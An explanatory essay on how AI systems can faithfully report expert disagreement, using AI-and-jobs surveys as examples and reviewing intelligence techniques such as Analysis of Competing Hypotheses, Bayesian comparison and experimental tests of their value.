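# Can AI Systems Report Unresolved Expert Disagreement Faithfully?

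## What a faithful account of expert disagreement contains

Experts disagree about many questions that other people have to act on, such as what to eat or how a new technology will change the job market. Non-experts seldom read the research themselves, so they rely on accounts of the dispute, which now often come from AI systems such as chatbots and search assistants that condense many sources into a few paragraphs. A faithful account gives the real positions, the reasons for them, who holds them and how much support each one has. Accounts can go wrong in two opposite ways. A forced verdict states a single conclusion as settled when experts and evidence leave the question open. False balance presents positions as evenly matched when expert opinion or the evidence clearly favours one.

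### One question, three answers

In May 2026 the Clark Center, which regularly polls a panel of prominent US economists, asked them whether they agreed that AI will substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. The Clark Center Forum's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* reports that, with answers weighted by each economist's stated confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, 23% disagreed, 2% strongly disagreed and 9% agreed.

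Suppose someone puts the same question to a chatbot. One possible reply is a forced verdict:

> No. Earlier technologies created more jobs than they destroyed, and AI will do the same.

The argument is a real one, and several of the panelists made some version of it. But the reply leaves out the two-thirds who would not commit themselves. A falsely balanced reply might run:

> Economists are evenly divided. Some believe AI will cause mass unemployment, while others believe it will not.

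Most panelists took no side, but among those who did, doubters outnumbered believers by almost three to one. This is a mild case because the panel as a whole was so unsure. In the serious cases, nearly all specialists agree, as they do on the human causes of climate change, but the reply makes it sound as if they don't.

A faithful reply takes more room. This one draws on the poll and on *The AI Labor Debate* (2026) by Teddy Tawil, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment that sorts the prominent views:

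> When the Clark Center Forum polled a panel of leading US economists in May 2026, about two-thirds were uncertain whether unemployment would rise substantially, a quarter doubted it and about a tenth expected it. Oliver Hart of Harvard, a panelist, expects dislocation but thinks people will find other jobs. Outside the panel, the economist Anton Korinek and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warn that AI may replace human work without creating enough new work to make up for it. The outcome depends largely on how soon firms can put capable systems to use and how many new jobs follow. Comparing employment at firms that have adopted AI with employment at similar firms that haven't would help settle the disagreement.

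A faithful account is specific about how much experts agree on each question. The same panel had firmer views on two related questions. Just over half agreed that AI would hurt the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, while 13% disagreed, and 69% thought it would make the returns to education more uncertain. A chatbot that answered "economists don't know" to all three questions would be right about the first but misleading about the third.

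### Kinds of disagreement

What a reporter should do, whether the reporter is a person or an AI system, depends on why the experts or the sources differ.

Sometimes experts accept the same facts but explain them differently. Since generative AI came into wide use, employment has fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies of this fall. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen measured a 13% relative decline for workers aged 22 to 25, which may be an early sign that AI is displacing beginners. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was unrelated to which firms had adopted AI, so the cause may be a broader change in demand or in how firms organise work. A reporter should state the shared fact once, give both explanations, and include the evidence that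 helps decide between them. If AI caused the fall, employment should have fallen more at the firms that use it. The Danish result is evidence against that explanation, though it is early and comes from one country.

When a small minority of experts disagrees with a consensus, a faithful account can describe the dissent, but it should first tell the reader how small the minority is. This matters in practice because people who believe that scientists disagree about climate change are less willing to support action on it, as *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* notes. A reporter can also overcorrect. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three language models with users who voiced scepticism about science. None of the models slid into false balance, but in one of them, Llama, language asserting the consensus roughly tripled. The size of a consensus doesn't depend on whether the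 user doubts it, so there seems to be no reason for the account of it to change. A minority that includes a sizeable share of the experts is harder to report, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* concedes that the best practice there is not obvious.

Differences in values need separate treatment. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 13.7% of economists supported a government job guarantee. Among the general public the figure was 57.1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study. Part of such a gap may be factual, since the two groups may expect different results from the policy. Part of it is probably about what people think a government owes to those out of work, and labour statistics can't resolve that part. *A model of faulty and faultless disagreement for post-hoc assessments* treats a disagreement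 as faultless when two people permissibly give different weights to the same streams of evidence, and as faulty when one of them has misunderstood the evidence. A reporter should name the value at stake when the disagreement is faultless and correct the error when it is faulty.

A faithful account clarifies what experts mean by their terms before reporting how much they disagree, since some disputes may disappear once the definitions are clear. In the Clark Center poll, Erik Hurst of Chicago Booth commented that labour-displacing technologies have historically lowered labour force participation without changing unemployment rates. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so two economists could expect the same number of people to lose their jobs permanently and still give opposite answers to the poll. Disagreements can also look larger than they are when forecasts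 measure different things. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares Daron Acemoglu's projection of a 0.71% productivity gain over ten years with Korinek's scenarios, which reach 18% growth a year. Acemoglu's figure is a forecast of the total gain from near-term adoption, while Korinek's is an annual rate in a modelled economy where AI can already do most human work. They do disagree, but by less than a direct comparison of these figures would suggest.

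Some claims conflict only for the person who has to act on them. In *Why do experts disagree?*, Deroover, Knight and colleagues (2022) point out that "wine is good for your heart" and "wine raises your risk of cancer" can both be true, yet the reader still wonders whether to drink it. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) suggest testing whether one person could accept all the answers at once. If so, the reporter should combine them rather than present them as a debate. Whether public transport is better than driving, for instance, depends on the city.

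Sometimes sources conflict because one is outdated or wrong. Cattan and colleagues searched for the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage and found pages that gave 35, 37 and 38. The reporter should give the most recent figure, since nobody holds these as rival positions. In another case, the reporter should correct a page that gave 30 May 2017 as a television season's release date, because that was the date of its last episode. Of the 458 search questions they collected, 115 had sources with conflicting opinions or research results, another 115 had complementary answers, 62 had outdated information and five had misinformation. They chose the questions partly to find conflicts, so the proportions are weak evidence about the web at large. Still, many of the apparent conflicts in the collection were not disputes among experts. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, in *From Evidence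 to Judgment*, conclude that some conflicts call for a balanced summary and others for a decisive correction, so no single style of answer suits them all.

### The parts of the account

Once a reporter has established that the dispute is real, they have to state each position and the reasons for it. Tawil describes three camps on AI and jobs. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade, the "patient" expect gradual change over several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more work than it removes. The alarmed case requires three premises to be true: AI becomes able to do most white-collar tasks, employers adopt it quickly, and new jobs fail to make up for the lost ones. Listing the premises separately shows that the patient reject the first two and the excited reject the third.

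Readers also need to know who holds each view. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, whom Tawil places among the excited, are venture capitalists. These interests don't refute their arguments, but most readers would want to know about them. Sorting people into camps can also misrepresent their views. Tawil counts the economist David Autor among the excited while noting that Autor called his hopeful view "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible". Acemoglu appears among the patient, but his comment in the Clark Center poll reads more like a warning. He wrote that a "pro-worker" path for AI would avoid such unemployment effects and that companies are not pursuing it.

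An account should also explain why informed people disagree, because readers given no explanation may supply a worse one. Deroover and colleagues sorted the causes of expert disagreement into ten types under three headings, which were the experts themselves (their competence, interests and outlook), the information they use, and the uncertainty inherent in science. They observe that laypeople tend to attribute disagreement to the experts' credibility. Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, had 605 Americans rate possible causes of scientific disputes, and found that differences in research methods clustered with differences in competence. Some readers who are told that two teams used different methods may well conclude that one team is incompetent. But competent people also disagree a great deal. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, an analysis of 134,000 reviews of grant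 applications, found 15% more disagreement where the reviewers were specialists in the applicant's field, possibly because specialists see more of the issues on which informed people differ.

The relative support for each position is the part most easily lost. Tawil gives each camp a chapter but doesn't count its members. The Clark Center poll reports counts but gives reasons only in scattered comments. A faithful account needs both counts and reasons, and it has to say whose support it is counting. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, highly accurate forecasters and the public, and found more disagreement within the groups than between them. Describing the dispute as economists against AI insiders, though natural, would miss that larger disagreement within each group.

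A faithful account also identifies the main source of the disagreement. Economists' larger disagreement about AI is over what very capable AI would do to the economy. Many people assume it is over how fast AI will improve, as Cunningham argued in 2025. Karger and colleagues tested that assumption by asking for forecasts under three fixed scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. If the pace of progress were the main issue, forecasts within each scenario should have been similar, but they mostly were not. The total variance of the forecasts is the variance within scenarios plus the variance between the scenarios' averages, and a thread quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) puts the second part at only 5.2% of the total. Tawil's first point of dispute combines the pace of progress with barriers to adoption, so his account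 fits this finding only in part. A reporter should attribute a claim about the main source of disagreement like any other claim.

Finally, the account should describe what evidence would settle the matter, if any could. The economists forecast that with rapid AI progress, US labour force participation would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030. If AI reaches the level of that scenario and participation hardly moves, those who expected a large effect will have been wrong. A fall would be harder to interpret, because an ageing population also lowers participation. The economists forecast a longer-run decline to 55% by 2050 and attributed only about half of it to AI. The survey closed in February 2026, and anyone who cites it should give that date, because expert opinion can become outdated.

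### Why one probability cannot report a dispute

Averaging experts' estimates can hide how much they disagree. If ten experts each put the chance of some event at 50%, the average is 50%, but it is also 50% if five of them say 10% and the other five say 90%.

Even a more sophisticated opinion pool, meaning a rule that combines several people's probabilities into one, gives 50% for the second panel if it treats all experts alike and treats the event and its opposite alike. Five of the experts put the chance of the event at 90% and five at 10%, so the chances they give of it not happening are also split evenly between 90% and 10%. The rule must therefore return the same figure for the event and its opposite, and because the two must add up to 100%, each is 50%.

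The two panels call for different reports. The first ten experts agree that the chances are even. In the second panel, each half thinks the other is badly mistaken, perhaps because only one side trusts a certain study or because they make different assumptions about how the world works. Finding out which side is right would move a reader from 50% to somewhere near 10% or 90%, so a decision-maker might sensibly pay for that research before acting. Reporting the spread helps, but it doesn't explain why the experts disagree or show how sure each one is of their own figure. In the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast for annual growth in 2050 was 3.5%, with an 80% credible interval from 1.0% to 7.0%. Reporting only the 3.5% would hide how uncertain that forecast was.

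An AI system can make the same mistake while appearing to represent people well. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case with two equal-sized groups. People in one group choose option A with probability 0.8, and those in the other with probability 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups' probabilities matches the overall average of 0.5 exactly but is off by 0.6 for each group.

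### How an AI system produces its account

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. These probabilities describe text and are not a survey of experts, even if the model has learned from a great deal of expert writing. Because each word depends on the ones before it, an answer that opens with "No" tends to continue with reasons for "No".

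Developers then adjust the model using human preferences. Usually, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices as a score, and the developers train the language model to give answers that score highly. Wu and Bodhwani note that this often merges people's differing judgments into a single reward signal. The averaging problem therefore also arises in training. If most raters prefer a confident answer, the score can favour confidence on questions where a minority of raters had good reason to want doubt.

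Many systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine finds documents related to the question, and the model writes its answer from passages of those documents added to its input. Taking passages out of context can make sources seem to disagree. Cattan and colleagues found that search snippets about when Toyota "first came" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, while the full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events. Mishra and colleagues warn that a system that treats all passages as interchangeable will write fluent, confident and wrong answers, and that refusing to answer whenever sources differ is no better.

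A deep research agent searches many sources over many steps, uses what it has read to choose the next search, and writes a long report with citations. It has a better chance of finding every position than a model given a handful of passages. But if several pages repeat one economist's estimate, citing them all will overstate how much support that estimate has.

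## How structured analytic techniques keep hypotheses open

An AI system with access to every relevant source can still misreport a dispute if it settles on one position early and interprets the remaining sources to fit. Intelligence analysts have the same problem with premature convergence, which means settling on one hypothesis before the evidence has ruled out the others. Intelligence agencies try to prevent this by teaching structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures for exposing assumptions and testing alternatives.

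An analyst wants to know which hypothesis is true, while someone reporting a dispute wants to know who believes what and why. The parts of structured analytic techniques that lay out the alternatives are therefore easier to apply to reporting than the parts that rank them.

### Where the techniques came from

The best-known technique is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed for CIA analysts working on especially difficult problems and published in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). He observed that most analysts pick the answer that seems most likely, look for evidence that supports it and stop once they have enough. They overlook that most of this evidence also fits other answers.

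Expertise can make the problem worse. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay in which Davis, a CIA veteran, recalls how the agency's Middle East specialists failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973. They knew both countries were mobilising. But they were confident that Egypt wouldn't fight before it had rebuilt its air force, so they took the mobilisation for training or defence. Their assessment that war was unlikely reached Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, hours after he had learned from other sources that it had begun.

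For years, these techniques were optional for analysts. That changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. One CIA weapons analyst later acknowledged that he or she had accepted senior analysts' view that the weapons existed and had searched the evidence expecting to find them. In the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, the U.S. Congress told the Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies carry out "alternative analysis", also called red-team analysis, "as appropriate". The act also provided for regular reviews of whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly. Its provisions on alternative analysis and tradecraft don't mention ACH, although some accounts say the act made structured techniques compulsory. The agencies themselves made such techniques a standard part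 of their training.

### The eight steps of ACH

The dispute over why young workers have lost ground in the occupations most exposed to AI can serve as an example.

The first step is to list every reasonable hypothesis before judging any of them, preferably in a group whose members think differently. Here the hypotheses might be that firms that adopt AI need fewer beginners, that demand for the work has weakened, or that firms have reorganised junior jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. Heuer warns against dropping a hypothesis at this stage just because nobody has found evidence for it. Such a hypothesis is unproven, but it isn't disproved until there is evidence against it. In 1998 the US intelligence community reported no indication that India would soon test a nuclear weapon, and India then did. If India was hiding its preparations, analysts shouldn't have expected to see them. Heuer advises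 anyone about to write "there is no evidence that" to ask first whether such evidence would be visible if the hypothesis were true.

In the second step, the analyst lists the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. The evidence includes the analyst's own assumptions, because these often strongly influence the conclusion. It also includes the absence of events that would be expected if a hypothesis were true.

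In the third step, the analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, then works across each row, judging how consistent that item is with each hypothesis. Heuer let analysts choose their own notation. A common scale runs from −2 for highly inconsistent to 2 for highly consistent, with 0 for neutral or not applicable. In the matrix below, the ratings are illustrative and the last two items of evidence are fictitious.

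| Evidence | Adopting firms need fewer beginners | Demand has weakened | Firms reorganised for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers' employment fell in exposed occupations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In Denmark, the fall was unrelated to which firms had adopted AI | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Executives say AI allowed them to hire fewer beginners | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Experienced workers in the same occupations kept their jobs | 1 | −1 | 1 |
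| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** | **0** |

Working across the rows shows which evidence is diagnostic, meaning more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Heuer compares undiagnostic evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but is little help in identifying the illness. The first row is undiagnostic because all three hypotheses are meant to explain it. The third is undiagnostic if executives would credit AI whatever the real cause. Heuer treated Saddam Hussein's public statements the same way in his own example, about whether Iraq would retaliate for the 1993 US bombing of its intelligence headquarters.

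In the fourth step, the analyst moves undiagnostic items to a separate list and reconsiders the hypotheses. Someone might propose that firms are hiring fewer beginners because they expect to use AI soon. The Danish result is weaker evidence against this version, since these firms may not have adopted AI yet.

In the fifth step, the analyst works down the columns and tries to disprove each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. In this matrix that is reorganisation, even though no item specifically supports it. It may rank first only because it is vague, or because nobody has looked for evidence against it. Heuer calls the ranking rough and tells analysts, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." An analyst who disagrees with the ranking has probably left something out of the matrix and should add it.

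The sixth step is to check how far the conclusion depends on a few items. The case against the first hypothesis depends entirely on the Danish study. Without that row, that hypothesis would tie with reorganisation, so the study is the item to recheck.

In the seventh step, the analyst reports how likely all the hypotheses are and explains why some are less likely than others. Heuer noted that analysts had seldom done this. Discussing alternatives made their reports longer, many analysts felt it made them less persuasive, and a reader might seize on a rejected alternative. Heuer also wanted analysts to be more specific than "probably true", which could mean anything from a 55% to an 85% chance.

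In the eighth step, analysts list future observations that would change their assessment, such as a study from another country comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't. Listing these in advance will make it harder for them to explain away a result that contradicts their assessment.

The completed matrix may be more useful than the ranking to someone reporting a dispute. If two economists fill in the same matrix and their ratings differ only on the Danish row, the reader learns exactly what they disagree about. Heuer himself suggested using the matrix this way. He also reported that people who use ACH commonly become less sure of their first answer. That helps only if they were too sure before, and later experiments have found little overall benefit to judgment.

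### A case where ACH and Bayes' rule disagree

ACH ranks hypotheses only by their negative ratings, so it can rank a hypothesis above one that the evidence as a whole makes more likely. Suppose an analyst rates how consistent five items of evidence are with two hypotheses, A and B. Four items are highly consistent with A and one is highly inconsistent with it. Three items are neutral towards B, one is consistent with it and one is mildly inconsistent with it. A's negative rating is −2 and B's is −1, so ACH ranks B above A.

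Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. It requires a likelihood for each item, which is the chance of seeing that item if the hypothesis is true. Dividing the likelihood under A by the likelihood under B gives a ratio that measures how strongly the item favours A. With two hypotheses, the rule is:

> odds of A against B after the evidence = odds before the evidence × the ratio for each item

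The likelihoods in this table are illustrative, but they fit the ratings.

| Item | Rating for A | Rating for B | Likelihood if A | Likelihood if B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If A and B were equally likely before the evidence, the starting odds are 1. We can multiply the ratios if the items are also independent, meaning that once we know which hypothesis is true, knowing one item doesn't help us predict the others. The result is 2 × 2 × 1.33 × 2 × 0.5, or about 5.3, so the odds are about 5.3 to 1 in favour of A. If one of the two must be true, A has a probability of about 84%.

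ACH reaches the opposite answer because only the fifth item, which favours B by 2 to 1, affects its totals. The other four items together favour A by more than 10 to 1.

### Why the methods part

Heuer set the positive ratings aside because, he argued, anyone can compile a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, whereas a single inconsistent item may be enough to reject one. Critics think this misapplies an idea of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observations can refute a universal claim, such as "all swans are white", but never prove it. But intelligence questions are mostly about particular situations, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon. A single report will rarely refute a claim like that, because the report may be mistaken or planted. Supporting evidence, however, can make the claim much more probable.

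Heuer's rule does work in some cases. If item 5 were almost impossible under A, with a likelihood of 0.001, B would lead by about 19 to 1 despite the other four items. B would also lead if items 1 to 4 each favoured A by only 1.1 to 1. The rule fails when several items moderately support a hypothesis and the evidence against it is far from decisive. Many expert disputes are probably like this, since a decisive result would tend to end them.

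The second criticism is that ACH never defines "consistent". The word could refer to the chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, or to the chance that the hypothesis is true given the evidence, and these can be very different. Most people with malaria have a fever, but in most places few people with a fever have malaria. "Consistent" might also mean only that the evidence resembles what the analyst imagines the hypothesis would produce. Even an analyst who always uses the first of these meanings has to decide where "neutral" ends. In the example, items 1, 2 and 4 each have a 40% chance of appearing if B is true. A stricter analyst could reasonably call that mildly inconsistent and rate each −1. B's total would then be −4, and A would rank above B on the same evidence.

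As a partial remedy, Heuer suggested that analysts enter in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true, which is the likelihood used in Bayes' rule. This step is optional and the usual scoring leaves it out, so analysts add ratings that may not mean the same thing from one cell to the next.

The third criticism concerns base rates, or how common or probable each hypothesis was before the evidence came in. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that ACH will diverge from Bayes' rule when these starting probabilities are far from equal. If B had started out ten times as likely as A, the same five items would leave B ahead by almost 2 to 1. If A had started out ten times as likely as B, A would lead by more than 50 to 1. The ACH totals are −2 and −1 in both cases. An analyst could add the base rate to the matrix as evidence, since Heuer's idea of evidence is broad enough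 to allow it, but the procedure does not ensure this.

Bayes' rule can mislead too. The likelihoods are often guesses, and a figure like 5.3 to 1 looks more exact than they are. The calculation also makes the strong assumption that the items are independent. If items 1, 2 and 4 all repeat one original report, they should count once, and A's lead shrinks to 1.3 to 1. ACH has the same problem, because three copies of an unfavourable report count three times against a hypothesis.

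### Techniques that test, generate or preserve

Davis distinguishes structured analysis, such as ACH, from challenge analysis, which analysts usually do after they have reached a strong consensus and may have become complacent. Agencies use both. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* includes several techniques simpler than ACH, which serve different purposes.

A key assumptions check takes an hour or two and tests a view that analysts already hold. They write the view down, then list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for it to hold. For each premise, they ask why it must be true and whether it would remain true in all conditions. Finally, they cut the list to the premises the view really depends on and note what information would undermine each. In 1973, the analysts assumed that Egypt needed a new air force before it could fight. Asking why might have led them to consider the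 Soviet-supplied missiles that Egypt planned to use against Israeli aircraft. A failed assumption can therefore point to a new hypothesis, although finding one is not the purpose of the check. The check also suits reporting because it produces lists like the one that separates the alarmed view of AI and jobs into three premises.

Devil's advocacy is a more combative test. An analyst states the opposite of the accepted judgment and builds the best case for that opposing view. The analyst reviews the original evidence, especially anything colleagues dismissed, searches for new evidence against the accepted judgment, and looks for faulty reasoning and hidden assumptions in the original case. Marchio's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War* traces the role to Pope Sixtus V, who created it in the late sixteenth century to vet candidates for sainthood. US intelligence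 officials tried to set up a formal version after the 1973 war, and several CIA directors saw it as a way to get divergent views into finished reports.

It is less clear whether devil's advocacy preserves dissent. Davis describes challenge analysis as "argument for argument's sake", aimed mainly at other analysts, who usually keep their original judgment afterwards. The exercise can still expose a weak argument, but an advocate may argue a case that nobody believes, so a faithful account of expert opinion shouldn't present the advocate's case as a position that some experts hold.

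Real dissent can disappear during ordinary review. Davis recalls that several months before the Berlin Wall fell, a CIA analyst drafted a paper arguing that the obstacles to German reunification were no longer strong enough to keep it off the agenda. Colleagues each asked for small changes that softened the argument, and a senior reviewer then all but removed it from the key judgments. Readers of the final paper would have had to search the text to find the original idea.

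Team A/Team B is the technique best suited to keeping competing hypotheses open. Managers form a team for each competing view, and each team reviews all the relevant information. It then writes its own paper setting out its assumptions, its main evidence and the reasoning that connects them. Each team also identifies missing information that would strengthen its case. The teams may then present their cases and rebut each other's before an independent jury, which asks questions and recommends further research. According to the CIA, senior officials often learn more from well-argued conflicting views than from an assessment that hides the differences.

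Having two teams write papers defending competing views is mainly a way to preserve dissent, though the rebuttals also test each view. Each team gets equal attention however many analysts share its view, and managers sometimes assign people to argue against their own opinion. The papers therefore show anyone reporting the dispute how good a case each side can make, but not how many analysts agree with it. A reader who sees only the two papers could easily assume, wrongly, that analysts are evenly split.

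What-if analysis mainly generates hypotheses. Analysts assume that an unlikely event has already happened and explain how it could have come about. They choose possible triggers, work backwards through what must have happened at each stage, list signs that events are moving in that direction, and consider the consequences. Because they don't have to argue over whether the event is likely, people who doubt it can still help describe a path to it. On the day the Berlin Wall fell, CIA experts were in the Oval Office explaining to President George H. W. Bush why this was unlikely to happen soon, when an aide suggested turning on the television. A what-if exercise that summer would have started by assuming the wall was already open. It couldn't have shown that the event was probable, because a vivid account of how something might happen isn't evidence that it will.

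Indicator lists test hypotheses over time. For each hypothesis, analysts list in advance the events, statements or activities they would expect if it were true. They review the lists regularly and favour the hypothesis whose indicators have changed most. When views are sharply divided, the lists can make the argument less personal if all sides agree on them beforehand. Simply counting indicators repeats a weakness of ACH, because an indicator that several hypotheses predict does little to show which is true. An adversary who knows what analysts are watching for can also fake the indicators.

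Writing the list down matters because people move their thresholds. A decade after the 1973 war, the supervisor of the CIA's Arab-Israeli military analysts told Davis how his team had missed it. They had decided not to panic until they saw a sign he called X. When X happened, they decided to wait for Y, and after Y they didn't want to get ahead of the Israelis until they saw Z. By the time they saw Z, the war had started.

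## What experiments on these techniques found

Intelligence agencies adopted these techniques mostly because they seemed likely to work. Heuer noted in 2009 that no part of the US intelligence community had the authority or the resources to test them systematically, according to *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Artner, Girven and Bruce. Most of the existing experiments test whether ACH makes people more accurate or less biased. They provide only indirect evidence about whether it helps anyone report a dispute.

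### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The most detailed test took place at a UK intelligence organisation, where researchers randomly assigned 50 analysts to use ACH or to work however they liked. The 25 in the ACH group had just received half a day's training in it. Most of the analysts were fairly new to the job, with an average of 14 months' experience.

In the fictional task, a government had captured a man from a region with four tribes, interviewed him under a truth serum, and wanted to know which tribe he belonged to. The analysts knew that the Acanda made up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. They also had 12 facts about the man and knew what share of each tribe fitted each description. For example, he didn't practise a religion, but 90% of the Acanda did, which counted against his being one of them.

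Bayes' rule can turn these numbers into a probability for each tribe. The calculation multiplies the tribe's share of the population by the chance that a member would match each of the 12 facts, then divides the result by the total for all four tribes. If the facts are independent within each tribe, the man has a 46% chance of being Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda. The researchers measured each analyst's error as the average gap between the analyst's four probabilities and these four.

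| | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Average error | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the facts | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Analysts who used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |

The man can belong to only one tribe, so the four probabilities should add up to 1, but both groups' totals were far above 1. When the researchers asked only whether he came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the two probabilities did add up to about 1. People often give the parts of a possibility a higher total probability than they give the whole.

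The ACH group's sums and errors were worse, but with 25 people in each group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The results show no sign that ACH helped, but they don't prove that it did harm.

ACH did clearly help analysts judge how useful each fact was for identifying the tribe. The researchers compared the analysts' ratings of usefulness with how much each fact really improved the odds of a correct identification, and ACH users did far better than the control group. But this didn't make them more accurate. In the control group, analysts who were good at spotting useful facts also tended to make smaller errors, while in the ACH group the two skills were almost unrelated. The researchers hadn't expected this. They tentatively suggested that working across the rows of the matrix draws attention to which evidence separates the hypotheses, but the analyst still has to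 combine the rows, and ACH's only method for doing so is to add up the negative ratings.

The analysts' written workings show that few ACH users followed the method exactly. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) found that 19 of the 25 ACH users counted both supporting and contrary evidence, and only five counted contrary evidence alone, as ACH requires. Of the 25 control analysts, 16 drew a matrix without being told to. The experiment therefore compared ACH with structures the control analysts devised themselves, which were often similar. About a third of each group picked the Conda as the most likely tribe.

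Defenders of ACH can fairly object that real analysts seldom get exact percentages or a complete list of hypotheses. Because the researchers supplied the hypotheses, participants also skipped most of the first step of ACH, which may be the most valuable step for someone trying to cover every position in a dispute. But it is hard to see why ACH's method of weighing evidence would help with imprecise numbers when it didn't help with exact ones.

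### Rescaling and averaging

The researchers got a much larger improvement by correcting the analysts' numbers afterwards. Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. The researchers replaced such answers with the closest set of numbers that adds up to 1, here 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. Across all 50 analysts, this cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Dividing each number by the total instead would have cut it to 0.13.

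They then combined the rescaled answers in an opinion pool. A plain average of all 50 analysts' answers had an error of 0.09, 61% lower than the original 0.23. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first three analysts. Giving more weight to analysts whose original numbers were more coherent didn't help, although it had in earlier studies.

The error fell by a similar amount when the researchers averaged randomly generated answers, so the 61% cut is not necessarily due to the wisdom of crowds. Random answers favour no tribe, so the average of many of them is close to 25% for each. That differs from the correct figures by 17, 10, 21 and 6 percentage points, an average error of 0.135. Someone who knew nothing about the tribes and answered 25% for each would have easily beaten the average analyst, and done about as well as the average analyst did after rescaling.

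The analysts' averages still contained some knowledge. As the researchers added more analysts to the pool, its ranking of the tribes got steadily closer to the correct one, which never happened when they added more random answers.

An agency that wants the best single estimate should probably pool several analysts' numbers. But the pooled figure wouldn't show whether the analysts agreed, as with the two panels of ten experts.

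### Other tests of ACH

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) used a real and much messier case, the April 1989 explosion in a gun turret on the battleship USS *Iowa*. The Navy considered three causes: a crewman had rammed the bags of gunpowder in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. Nobody has conclusively established which is right.

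The participants were 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches and, after each batch, divided 100 points among the three explanations. The researchers arranged the evidence so that the early batches favoured ramming and sabotage, while the later ones made friction the best-supported explanation. People who had settled on an answer early would be slow to move their points.

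Participants gave more weight to evidence that fitted what they already believed, though they still recognised contrary evidence as contrary. A report could similarly list every objection correctly but give them too little weight. ACH reduced this bias only in people without experience as analysts, partly because the experienced analysts were less biased to begin with, and it didn't seem to make anyone more willing to switch explanations. The study, which Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) published again under the same title, split 24 people by both method and experience, so a few people could have produced this pattern.

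Later tests were mostly larger and no more encouraging. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports that Whitesmith (2019) found ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which evidence arrives. It also describes an experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin in which people judged probabilities before and after using ACH. Their judgments became less coherent and were no more accurate than a control group's. When two pieces of evidence were perfectly correlated, so that the second added nothing, ACH users tended to count both, and did so even more when the researchers made the duplication easier to see. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to use a matrix on a public dispute, where many sources repeat one another.

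In their own experiment, Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was vague, like real intelligence, and consisted of a background check with one answer marked "likely" or "highly likely" and two informants with reliability ratings. The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers asked participants beforehand what probability they attached to each phrase and rating, then used Bayes' rule to calculate what each person should conclude from their own numbers.

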